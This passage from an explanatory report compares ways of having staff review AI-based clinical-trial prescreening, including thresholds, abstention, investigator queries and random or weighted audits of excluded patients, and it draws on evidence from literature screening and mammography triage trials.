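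To find all 38, staff would have had to review nearly 1,700 exclusions. This would have added about three participants, since only 7.6% of the patients found eligible enrolled. One-sided review was therefore probably sensible for this trial, which had more candidates than its staff could review. A trial with only 60 possible candidates in the whole region would be different, because staff could soon finish the charts labelled eligible and would have only the excluded patients left to consider.

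The study gives little information about which eligible patients the tool missed. The eligibility rate for Hispanic patients was 18.3% in the AI group and 9.4% in the manual group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show how many eligible patients the tool overlooked. Three of the researchers, including Blood, hold equity in an AI company, AIwithCare, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the study.

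Some breast cancer screening programs are testing whether software can rule people out without a human check. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women in which radiologists did not read two-thirds of the exams because the AI had ruled them out. These programs can eventually count many of their mistakes, because a cancer that the software misses tends to show up later. A hospital that wrongly excludes a patient from a trial has no similar way to discover the mistake, so the mammography results are a weak argument for leaving trial exclusions unreviewed.

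### Widening the list that people see

A site can keep one-sided review and lose fewer eligible patients by making the AI more lenient. In *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials Using AI*, Liu, Gong and colleagues loosened the criteria their software applied. This kept wrong exclusions to a minimum, and experts then checked the longer list. Consent and enrolment didn't rise in proportion to the number of patients identified. The lower TRIAGE cut-off described earlier works the same way.

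Whether lowering the cut-off is worth the staff time depends on how many ineligible patients come with each eligible one. Suppose that lowering it in the 1,000-patient example adds 50 patients for review, 10 of them eligible. Staff would halve the number of wrong exclusions with about 17 hours of chart reading. If only one of the next 50 patients is eligible, they would need another 17 hours to recover that one person. A site can therefore lower the cut-off in steps and stop when a step recovers too few patients for the time it takes.

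A ranked list makes those steps easier. *Impact of Large Language Models on Trial-to-Patient Matching Efficiency* describes software that gives each patient a match score so that staff can start with the most promising patients. The software first selected candidates for a breast cancer trial by tumor type, stage and biomarkers. For each remaining question, such as whether the patient had a second cancer, it retrieved 16 snippets of about 1,000 characters from the patient's record and gave them to GPT-4o.

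If staff never reach the bottom of such a list, the patients there are excluded in effect, though not formally. An eligible patient can end up there because the software retrieved the wrong 16 snippets, and staff won't correct that mistake unless they reach the patient's name.

### Two thresholds with people in between

A system with one threshold must label every patient either eligible or excluded. A system that can abstain has two thresholds. It excludes patients who score below the lower one, labels those who score above the upper one eligible, and sends the rest to a person. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals agree on these thresholds before they test a clinical AI system. It also suggests a second look or a second signature where one kind of error is worse than the other.

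The costs introduced earlier show where the thresholds should go. As before, *p* is the chance that a patient is eligible, *R* the cost of a review, *d* the share of eligible patients whom the reviewer recognizes, and *w* the share of ineligible patients whom the reviewer passes on. The lower threshold is the value of *p* at which a review starts to pay for itself, which follows from the earlier formula:

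lower threshold = [*R* + *w* × *C*(inclusion)] / [*d* × *C*(exclusion) + *w* × *C*(inclusion)]

At the upper threshold, the choice is between reviewing the patient and going straight to formal screening. Skipping the review costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(inclusion). The review costs *R*, plus (1 − *p*) × *w* × *C*(inclusion) for ineligible patients who get through, plus *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*(exclusion) for eligible patients whom the reviewer turns away. The two options cost the same when

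*p* = [(1 − *w*) × *C*(inclusion) − *R*] / [(1 − *w*) × *C*(inclusion) + (1 − *d*) × *C*(exclusion)].

With the invented costs of $28 for a review, $10,000 for a wrong exclusion and $4,000 for a wrong inclusion, the thresholds are as follows:

| Reviewer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes 90% of eligible patients, passes on 2% of ineligible ones | 1.2% | 79% |
| Recognizes 60% of eligible patients, passes on 2% of ineligible ones | 1.8% | 49% |

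A less accurate reviewer should see fewer patients. The threshold that changes the most is the upper one, above which patients skip review and go straight to formal screening. For example, if a reviewer turns away four in ten eligible patients, sending them a patient who is 60% likely to be eligible does more harm than sending that patient straight to formal screening.

The thresholds apply to each patient's chance of being eligible, not to the average. An average of 2.3% among excluded patients could come from 800 patients with almost no chance and 75 with a chance of about one in four. If the scores separate those two groups, a reviewer could find nearly all the wrong exclusions by reading those 75 charts.

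This requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the patients with a score of 2% are eligible. Many systems' scores aren't meant as probabilities. TrialGPT 2.0's score of 0 to 100, for example, measures how well the trial fits the patient, which includes more than eligibility. A hospital that uses such a score would first have to find out what share of patients in each score range is eligible, which requires reading some charts below the lower threshold.

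MSK-MATCH, built at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, shows how many cases a system that can abstain might leave for people. Rosenthal reports a test on 88,518 documents from 731 patients considered for six breast cancer trials. The system resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% to people. The combined process had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%, matching or exceeding those of people alone and the AI alone.

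At that rate, people would review 381 of every 1,000 cases. This would take 127 hours at 20 minutes each, or about four and a half hours at the 43 seconds that Rosenthal reports for reviewers who had the AI's explanations. The staff time needed therefore depends heavily on whether 43 seconds is enough for an independent check.

A sensitivity of 98.4% means the process missed about 1.6% of eligible cases. At that rate, it would have missed one or two of the 100 eligible patients in the earlier example instead of 20. But the figure covers both automatic and human decisions, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were automatic exclusions that nobody saw or mistakes by the reviewers. The test was also retrospective and used one hospital's records. A center whose patients have much of their history in another hospital's files might have to send far more cases to human reviewers.

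Abstention helps only if the system is uncertain about the cases it would otherwise get wrong. A system that treats a missing result as a negative test could give a score near zero to the woman whose PIK3CA result never reached her record. That score would fall below the lower threshold, so no reviewer would see her case. The earlier test of Qwen suggests that this could happen often with some models.

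### Asking the investigator for the missing fact

A person who reviews an uncertain case may find nothing in the record that the AI missed. Kern's system, TrialTriage, therefore emails the investigator, who may know the missing facts. A language model extracts seven facts from each patient's description and uses the investigator's reply to fill in any that are missing. A program with fixed rules sorts the patients. If the investigator doesn't reply, the system sends a second request after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48 hours.

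The investigator also receives a list of the patients labelled "not eligible" and a final email requesting approval of all the labels. Unlike one-sided review, TrialTriage therefore shows the investigator its exclusions. But the investigator receives a specific question only about the ambiguous cases, so they could easily approve the "not eligible" list without opening a chart.

Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic patients, and it labeled all of them correctly. This shows that the program followed its rules, but is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on real records. Each patient's description was only two or three sentences long, and language models wrote the descriptions around the same seven criteria the program applied. Kern therefore presents the results as a proof of concept.

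The perfect score also came after a correction. In the first run on one set of 30 patients, the program disagreed with more than half of the reference answers because it recognized "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern changed the rule and ran the test again. A hospital using the program might not have reference answers to expose such a mistake, so the program could mislabel patients for months because their doctors used a different name for the same disease.

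The test of investigator replies included only six of the ambiguous cases. Four got a definite label, and two stayed ambiguous because the replies contained nothing useful. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

According to earlier studies that Kern cites, 20% to 25% of patients can't be classified at prescreening because information is missing or ambiguous. At that rate, a site that screened 1,000 patients would have 200 to 250 questions for its investigators. Answering them at two minutes each would take a physician seven or eight hours, and longer if the physician had to look something up.

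A patient can also lose a place in the trial while the site waits for an answer. Kern cites a study in which 20% of patients started another treatment within 48 hours of a scan showing that their cancer had grown. A site could reduce this risk by asking urgent questions by phone or sending them to a second doctor, and using email only for patients whose treatment isn't about to change.

### How clinicians respond when the AI abstains

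Designs in which the AI abstains on uncertain cases assume that a person will judge those cases as well as they would have without any AI. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on acute respiratory failure, this assumption held only in part.

The 259 clinicians worked through cases based on 45 real patients, each of whom could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the predictions the AI marked for withholding.

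| | Without AI | With the AI's mostly wrong predictions | With those predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians still failed to give needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Accuracy recovered less than half of what it had lost, reaching 55% compared with 62% without AI, although this remaining difference could be due to chance.

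Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a missing AI score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have thought first of the conditions that did have scores. If the AI showed a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, a clinician might think of pneumonia more easily and stop there. The researchers offered both explanations after the fact, and the experiment wasn't designed to choose between them.

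Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work accounted for most of the rise in missed treatments. Their rate went up by 13 percentage points when the AI abstained, compared with 2 points among those who had used one. This suggests that practice could help, but the group that had used a tool also included more physicians and older clinicians, which could explain the difference instead.

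Treating a patient isn't the same as screening one, so the result doesn't apply directly to coordinators. If coordinators did take "uncertain" to mean "absent", abstention could increase wrong exclusions on inclusion criteria and wrong inclusions on exclusion criteria. For example, when the system marks a criterion "uncertain", they would exclude a patient who does have a required mutation and keep one who has had a disqualifying stroke.

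The effect may also be smaller if the system abstains on every criterion for a patient. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of wildlife conservation by Bondi and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and abstention reduced the harm from wrong answers. A coordinator who sees no labels for a patient has no favorable or unfavorable ones to compare with a missing label, but has to check every criterion, which takes more time.

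A more specific message than "uncertain" might avoid both problems. For example, "The record contains no PIK3CA test; ask the oncologist" identifies the missing information and the next step. The software could also require the coordinator to choose "met", "not met" or "asked" before it closes the case, so that an unanswered question never counts as an exclusion. Nobody seems to have tested either change in trial screening.

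The experiment favored abstention because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so people would still see some wrong predictions in addition to having others withheld.

### Automatic exclusion on firm facts

A site can also sort exclusions by the type of evidence used. The software excludes patients on its own based on clear-cut facts such as age, and a coordinator reviews every exclusion based on a doctor's notes or missing data.

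A fact is firm enough to exclude a patient without a person's review if the hospital stores it in a coded field, the field isn't blank, and the fact won't change in the patient's favor while the trial is recruiting. An 84-year-old man fails an upper age limit of 80. A 17-year-old girl fails a lower limit of 18, but if the trial will recruit for another year, the software should screen her again when she turns 18. A blood pressure reading is also coded, but it may be different next week.

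An automatic filter can easily end up relying on less reliable data, as happened in the database query that came before RECTIFIER. The query required a measurement of the heart's pumping strength within 24 months. If a patient's last heart scan took place at another hospital, that field could be blank and the query would exclude the patient, even though the scan would have met the criterion. The query ran before the researchers divided the patients into groups, so neither the staff nor the AI could have recovered anyone it removed.

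There is some support for treating simple criteria differently. Claessens and colleagues found that language models disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria, whether measured in words or characters. No other feature of the criteria made a significant difference. Age limits are very short criteria, but length is only a rough guide. "No active infection" is also short, and assessing it depends entirely on what doctors have written.

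The case for reviewing the other exclusions is stronger because staff often disagreed when the model in Callies and colleagues' test classified a patient as meeting an exclusion criterion.

Suppose that in the 1,000-patient example, 500 of the 875 exclusions rest on firm facts and the other 375 rest on notes or missing data. Suppose also that the first group includes 2 of the 20 wrong exclusions, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a date of birth, and the second includes the other 18. The false omission rate is then 0.4% in the first group and 4.8% in the second, so a hospital that considers a wrong exclusion 30 times as bad as a wrong inclusion should accept the label for the first group and question it for the second.

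The coordinator would need 12.5 hours to check the deciding criterion for the 375 patients at two minutes each. If they caught 60% of the 18 wrong exclusions and doubted 2% of the correct ones, they would then read 18 charts in full, which would take six hours at 20 minutes each. This review would recover about 11 patients, at roughly 1.7 hours per patient. Checking all 875 exclusions the same way would take about 39 hours, or 3.2 hours per patient recovered, and would recover only one more patient.

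The saving depends on putting each criterion in the right group. In Stanford's *Clinician review of missingness policies*, a trial-matching team drafted rules for what its system should do when a note doesn't mention something a criterion asks about, and asked clinicians to review 29 of them. The team warns that a wrong rule either rejects patients who should have matched or sends patients for needless checks. A site could draft and review rules in the same way to decide which exclusions a person should review.

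It would then need to see what each step does in practice. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* proposes comparing the exclusion rate, the final number of eligible patients and the review time across stages, from the filter on coded data to human reading. If a filter meant to apply only an age limit removes 40% of a clinic's patients, somebody should find out why before the AI reads any notes.

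### Separate searches that staff merge

In all of these designs, the AI decides first and people respond. People can instead search without seeing the AI's answer, then merge their list with the AI's. The tumor board study of TrialGPT 2.0 at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, described earlier, used this design. The system worked from the same case notes as the clinicians and searched a list of up to 1,871 trials.

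Fang and colleagues report that 69% of the board's 54 recommendations came only from the AI. The clinicians' own search found at least one recommended trial for 11 of the 27 patients, and the merged list included at least one for 21. For the other six patients, neither search found a trial that the board recommended.

The AI's list would have been a poor replacement for the clinicians' search because it contained only 8 of the 17 recommended trials that the clinicians found (47%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 69%). The same system had a sensitivity of 87.3% in its retrospective test, where it judged nine trials per patient instead of picking from more than a thousand.

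In three cases, all of the final recommendations came from the clinicians. In two of these, described above, the AI applied rules about prior treatment too literally. In the third, it ranked trials lower because the patient functioned poorly and had severe illnesses, including advanced dementia. The clinicians kept those trials for discussion, although these problems might well have prevented the patient from enrolling. Fang and colleagues didn't follow patients to referral, consent or enrolment, so they couldn't tell which of the 54 recommendations led to any of these steps.

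Merging the lists also gave the board more to read. The AI proposed 339 trials, about 13 per patient, and the board recommended 45 of them. Of the rest, only 12 were ineligible. The board judged that the other 282 were open to the patient but not worth pursuing, for example because a standard treatment looked better.

Two independent searches allow a rough estimate of how many trials both missed. The clinicians found 17 trials, including 8 of the 45 the AI recommended, or 18%. If they found the same share of all suitable trials, there were about 96 (17 × 45/8), and both searches missed about 40. The estimate assumes that a trial's being found in one search doesn't affect its chance of being found in the other. That assumption is probably wrong, because clinicians can draw on their memory of trials at their own center, so the estimate is best used only as a warning that a merged list may still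 be far from complete.

Unlike the tumor board, which searched for trials that suited one patient, a coordinator usually searches for patients who suit one trial. Having staff screen everyone separately would make using AI pointless, but many sites already have a second list because doctors refer patients who they think might qualify. A coordinator could compare those referrals with the AI's labels and read the chart wherever the two disagree.

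For instance, doctors might refer 40 of the 1,000 patients in the example, 30 of them eligible. If their choices are unrelated to the AI's errors, the system will have excluded about 6 of the 30, along with 9 or 10 of the ineligible patients they referred. Reading those 16 charts would take a little over five hours, or less than an hour for each eligible patient recovered. The method can't help patients whom no doctor thought to refer. These may be the same patients whose records the AI reads badly, since a doctor has less reason to remember someone they have met only once.

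### The designs compared

The table applies each design to the 1,000-patient example, assuming that a full chart review takes 20 minutes and a short check takes two. Each design starts with the same 20 wrong exclusions. The hours include reading the 125 charts labelled eligible, except where the table gives a different group.

| Design | Whom people review | Workload | Wrong exclusions that remain |
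|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided review | The 125 patients labelled eligible | 42 hours | All 20 |
| Lower cut-off or ranked list | The 125, plus the next-highest scores | 42 hours, plus 20 minutes for each extra chart | Eligible patients who score below the point where staff stop |
| Two thresholds | Only the middle band, 381 patients at MSK-MATCH's rate | 127 hours, or 4.5 hours at 43 seconds each | Patients whom the system excludes with confidence, and any whom reviewers reject because they take "uncertain" to mean "no" |
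| Questions to the investigator | Only patients with missing or unclear facts, about 200 to 250 | 7 to 8 hours of a physician's time at two minutes each | Patients whose questions go unanswered, and any whom the system excludes without asking |
| Automatic exclusion on firm facts only | The 125, plus short checks of 375 exclusions | About 60 hours | About 9: 2 from wrong coded data and 7 that the short check misses |
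| AI labels merged with doctors' referrals | The 125, plus about 16 referred patients whom the AI excluded | About 47 hours | About 14, none of whom a doctor referred |

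## Checking the exclusions that nobody reviewed

All these designs leave some exclusions unread or only partly checked. A hospital can estimate how many of those exclusions are wrong by auditing a random sample of them.

To run such an audit, staff list every patient the system ruled out and nobody reviewed, and a computer picks a random sample. A coordinator checks each sampled chart against the protocol without seeing the AI's label. The share of sampled patients who turn out to be eligible is the estimated false omission rate.

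### What a sample of 100 can show

A recent example comes from screening papers rather than patients. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reviewed research on glucose sensors. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the titles and abstracts of 436 papers and excluded 339. Lee and Kim later re-read a random 100 of the 339 and found that the model had wrongly excluded 2, an estimated rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). At that rate, the 239 papers they didn't re-read would contain about 5 more wrong exclusions, or about 17 at the top of the interval.

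A patient's chart is longer and messier than an abstract, so the 2% can't be used to predict the error rate in trial screening. But an audit of 100 charts that found 2 errors would have the same wide interval.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random charts are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

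(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 100 charts contains no errors, the limit is near 3%, and with 300 charts it is near 1%. In a second audit, Lee and Kim found no errors in 100 papers from a later search and reported a limit of 3.6%. Their limit is slightly higher because they used a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

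How many excluded charts a hospital needs to review depends on the decision it faces. If it considers a wrong exclusion 30 times as bad as a wrong inclusion, it should accept the AI's exclusions when the false omission rate is below 3.2% (1/31). Finding no wrong exclusions in a sample of 100 would just about support accepting the AI's exclusions, but finding 2 would not.

Reading 300 charts at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, although a reader who finds a clear failure early can stop there. A site could also read 25 charts a month and combine the results after a year, if the AI system, the protocol and the mix of patients haven't changed.

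### Hiding the label from the reader

Lee and Song (2026) found how much a visible label can matter while reviewing studies for *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, which covers when surgeons should operate on a type of pelvic fracture. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed excluding 77 papers based on their abstracts, and one of the researchers checked each proposal and agreed with all 77. The other researcher then read ten of these abstracts without knowing the earlier decisions and would have kept two, both of which were eligible. The original reviewer then re-read the other 75 without seeing the AI's proposals or the earlier decisions, and found four more eligible papers.

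At least 6 of the 77 exclusions (8%) were therefore wrong, and the same person had approved all of them. Hiding the label may not explain the whole change, because by then the reviewer knew there were errors. Still, if a reviewer never overturns a label, that is poor evidence that the labels are right.

A reader who can't see the labels may still guess that nearly every chart in an audit is ineligible. To prevent this, Lee and Song mixed five papers that had passed screening into the 30 they audited. A trial site could similarly mix in charts labelled eligible.

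Readers also make mistakes. Suppose the false omission rate is really 2.3%, and the reader recognizes 90% of eligible patients but wrongly passes 2% of ineligible ones. The measured rate would be about 4%, and nearly half of the apparent errors would be the reader's. The investigator or a second coordinator should therefore confirm each apparent error. In their own audit, Lee and Kim changed their verdict on two papers, rejecting one they had first judged eligible and accepting one they had first agreed to exclude.

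Trained reviewers also disagree about patients. The two who set the reference answers for Claessens and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Why a low rate can hide a large loss

In the 1,000-patient example, an audit would estimate the false omission rate of 2.3%, not the 20% of eligible patients whom the system loses. To find the 20%, a site also needs the number of eligible patients the system did find:

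share of eligible patients lost = wrong exclusions / (wrong exclusions + right inclusions)

The table applies this to three possible audits of the 875 exclusions, given the 80 right inclusions.

| Audit result | Plausible false omission rate | Wrong exclusions among the 875 | Share of eligible patients lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 100 charts | 0.2% to 7.0% | 2 to 61 | 2% to 43% |
| 7 errors in 300 charts | 0.9% to 4.7% | 8 to 41 | 9% to 34% |
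| No errors in 300 charts | up to about 1% | up to almost 9 | up to 10% |

So even after 300 clean charts, the system could be losing a tenth of the eligible patients. (The exact limit is slightly lower, at 7 patients, because the 300 charts are a large part of the 875.)

Real audits show the same gap. Lee and Song found that they had wrongly excluded six papers. Those six were 1.6% of the 374 papers they had excluded, but 16% of the 37 that belonged in their review.

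A similar rate can also be harmless. *Reliability and Efficiency of the CAPRI-3 Metastatic Prostate Cancer Registry* describes an algorithm that selected patients for a registry of patient records for research. In its first test, 5 of its 452 exclusions (1.1%) were wrong. It correctly included 1,040 patients and left 349 undecided, 169 of whom staff could include. The five wrongly excluded patients were therefore only about 0.4% of those who belonged in the registry.

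The share of eligible patients lost to wrong exclusions is harder to measure directly, because a site needs a group of patients it knows to be eligible. For the protocol with only one eligible patient, whom ChatGPT-4.0 found, Krückel and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%.

Lawyers faced this problem earlier, when they began using software to find relevant documents for lawsuits. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines "elusion" as the proportion of relevant documents among those nobody has reviewed, the legal counterpart of the false omission rate. Some early projects relied on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. But Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, argue that even samples of about that size give only a coarse estimate of recall,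 or sensitivity. Such a sample may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. They add that if the people reviewing the sample can guess how someone previously classified a document, the estimate could be wrong by any amount.

Grossman and Cormack also criticize vendors for testing only one step of a longer process. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human readers keep 75% of what the software kept, the whole process finds 42%. Trial screening has similar steps. If a database query keeps 90% of eligible patients, the AI keeps 80% of those, and the coordinator keeps 90% of what the AI kept, the site finds about 65%. An audit of the AI's exclusions would examine only the middle step, so the sample should also include patients the query removed. The registry team, for instance, dropped the algorithm's exclusions after the first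 test and added criteria to the query instead. A count of the algorithm's errors would no longer include eligible patients the new query missed.

### Looking harder where errors are likely

A random sample can easily miss a few errors that share a cause. Alkhafaji, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial*, describe a public hospital system in Fort Worth, Texas, that looked for participants with a database query instead of AI. The query selected 123 of 829 patients. A coordinator read their charts, and 18 of the 123 were eligible.

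Clinicians came across three more eligible patients whom the query had missed. Two had no diagnosis code for estrogen-receptor-positive cancer, which the trial required. The third was taking a hormone treatment that was missing from the medication list. Alkhafaji and colleagues don't claim a sensitivity of 86% (18 of 21), because nobody read all the remaining charts, which may have included other eligible patients.

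If those three were the only errors among the 706 unselected patients, a random audit of 100 charts would have a 63% chance of missing all three. An audit aimed at patients with a missing code or an incomplete medication list would be much more likely to find at least one.

A weighted audit sorts exclusions into groups and takes more charts from the riskier ones. These could include exclusions based on missing data, exclusions of patients treated at several hospitals, and exclusions based on long criteria. Claessens and colleagues found more disagreement between models and people on long criteria. In the earlier example, 500 exclusions are based on firm facts and include 2 errors, while 375 are based on notes or missing data and include 18. A random sample of 100 charts would contain about two errors on average, while a sample of 80 charts from the riskier group and 20 from the other would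 contain about four.

The site then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If the 80 charts contain 4 errors and the 20 contain none, the raw error rate is 4%, but the estimate for all exclusions is 2.1% (375 × 5% / 875). Even with no errors in the 20 charts, the upper limit on that group's error rate is about 14%, or 70 of the 500 patients. Lee and Song's audit has the same limitation, because they found no errors in a sample of 20 of the 297 papers excluded by title alone.

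Comparing error rates between patient groups takes far more charts. Suppose 4.5% of exclusions are wrong for patients with fragmented records and 1.7% for those with complete records, as in the earlier example. A hospital would need to read about 600 charts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few trials have that many exclusions in both groups, so the hospital would have to combine audits from several trials that use the same system. For a single trial, reading every exclusion in the smaller group may be more useful.

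Auditors should judge patients against the protocol, not the site's own filters. The Fort Worth query dropped anyone without a cancer clinic visit in the past year. It also dropped anyone whose preferred language was neither English nor Spanish, because the consent forms came only in those languages. About 7% of the 829 patients preferred another language. An auditor who applied the same filters would count everyone they dropped as correctly excluded.

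A site should also decide in advance which sample results would lead staff to read more exclusions. If they find two errors in the sample from one group, for instance, they could re-read every exclusion in that group, much as Lee and Song did with their abstracts.

### What to record for each exclusion

Auditors can sort exclusions into groups only if the system records why it made them. A useful log would contain the following:

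| What to record | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| The date of the label, and the versions of the AI system, its instructions and the protocol | Find every label that an update could change |
| The step that removed the patient: query, AI or person | See where the site is losing eligible patients |
| Every criterion the patient failed, with the passage used and its date | Sort exclusions by reason and spot old evidence |
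| Whether each fact was in the record, assumed or missing | Sample exclusions based on missing data more heavily |
| Any human judgement, and whether the person had seen the label | Tell independent agreement from mere acceptance |
| A date for the next check, if the reason could change | Screen the patient again at the right time |

Lee and Song kept the AI's proposals and the human decisions in separate columns of their workbook, so readers can tell that the reviewer originally accepted all 77 exclusions. If a coordinator's decision overwrites the AI's label, nobody can later count how often the two matched.

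Researchers may also need these records to publish the trial. The *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials* is a checklist for trials that use routinely collected data. Researchers who follow it explain how readers can get the codes and algorithms that identified eligible participants, how accurate and complete the data were, and how the team checked this. In one of its examples, a rule for finding people with diabetes had an estimated sensitivity of 0.91. The checklist covers published reports, so it doesn't require sites to log every exclusion, but a site without a log would struggle to supply this information.

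### When to screen again

A patient who is correctly excluded can become eligible while the trial is still enrolling. The Fort Worth team ran its final query once, on 7 June 2024, and the trial stayed open until 12 November 2025. Participants needed 24 to 60 months of earlier hormone treatment. A woman who started treatment in October 2022 would have failed that criterion in June 2024 but could have met it from October 2024, with a year left to enrol. A monthly query could have found her if the team had also moved its range of diagnosis dates, which ended in March 2022.

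For some exclusions, the software can work out the date of the next check. If a protocol bars patients for six months after a heart attack and a man had one on 10 March, the software should screen him again on 10 September. An exclusion based on a blood value has no such date, so a new result should trigger the check. Either way, the software must then assess all the other criteria, because it may have stopped at the first one the patient failed.

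Protocol changes can affect many patients at once. If an amendment raises the upper age limit from 80 to 85, staff can search the log for everyone who failed on age, including the 84-year-old man in the earlier example. If an amendment adds an exclusion, they need to recheck the patients labelled eligible. Trials also open and close groups of places for patients. In the tumor board study, Fang and colleagues refreshed their list of trials every week to catch changes in recruitment status and in which parts of a trial were available.

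A new version of the AI system needs a new audit as well as new labels. Finding no errors in the 300 charts from the old version doesn't guarantee that the new version's exclusions will be correct.

### A trial that left most mammograms unread

Breast cancer screening shows one way to test exclusions that no person reviews. The trial of 31,301 women mentioned earlier took place in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers had every woman's exam read in two ways. In the standard reading, two radiologists read the exam without AI. They worked independently, according to a copy of the trial's registration, BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. In the other, AI software scored each exam from 1 to 10. It classified exams scoring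 1 to 7 as normal, with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

| | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, and standard reading missed 54 that the AI strategy found. Eleven of the 24 were among the 19,917 exams that the software had classified as normal. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis exams, which build up a three-dimensional image of the breast. Radiologists missed the other 13 while reading the exams with the AI's help.

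The 11 cancers were 0.06% of the unread exams but 4.4% of the 252 cancers that either strategy found. The software therefore missed a much smaller share than the AI system in the 1,000-patient example, even before counting the extra cancers it helped to find. Callbacks increased too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary reading. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers called for further studies of the legal and safety questions raised by leaving low-risk exams unread.

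More than 11 cancers may have been missed, because both strategies could have overlooked some. The trial couldn't compare the strategies by counting cancers that appeared between screening rounds, since every woman had both. A Swedish trial could make that comparison because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that over two years, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed a cancer between rounds, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. But according to ecancer, at least one radiologist still read every exam, so the trial tested less human review rather than none.

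A Norwegian study gives some support to the Spanish result. Its researchers applied AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis exams and estimated that leaving low-risk exams to the software could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening (described in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

A similar study of trial screening would need the AI and trained staff to screen the same patients independently, with the staff reading every chart, including those the AI excluded. A third person would settle disagreements, and coordinators would follow eligible patients through consent and formal screening. Staff would contact anyone whom either method found, so no patient would lose a chance to take part. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what loss of eligible patients is acceptable, and include hospitals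 where many patients have fragmented records.

Such a study would be expensive. If the AI's sensitivity is about 90%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 eligible patients. If 10% of patients are eligible, staff would have to read about 1,400 charts. With two people reading each chart for 20 minutes, that would take more than 900 hours. A trial site would have to pay for nearly all of this reading, whereas in Córdoba two radiologists would have read every mammogram anyway as part of routine screening.
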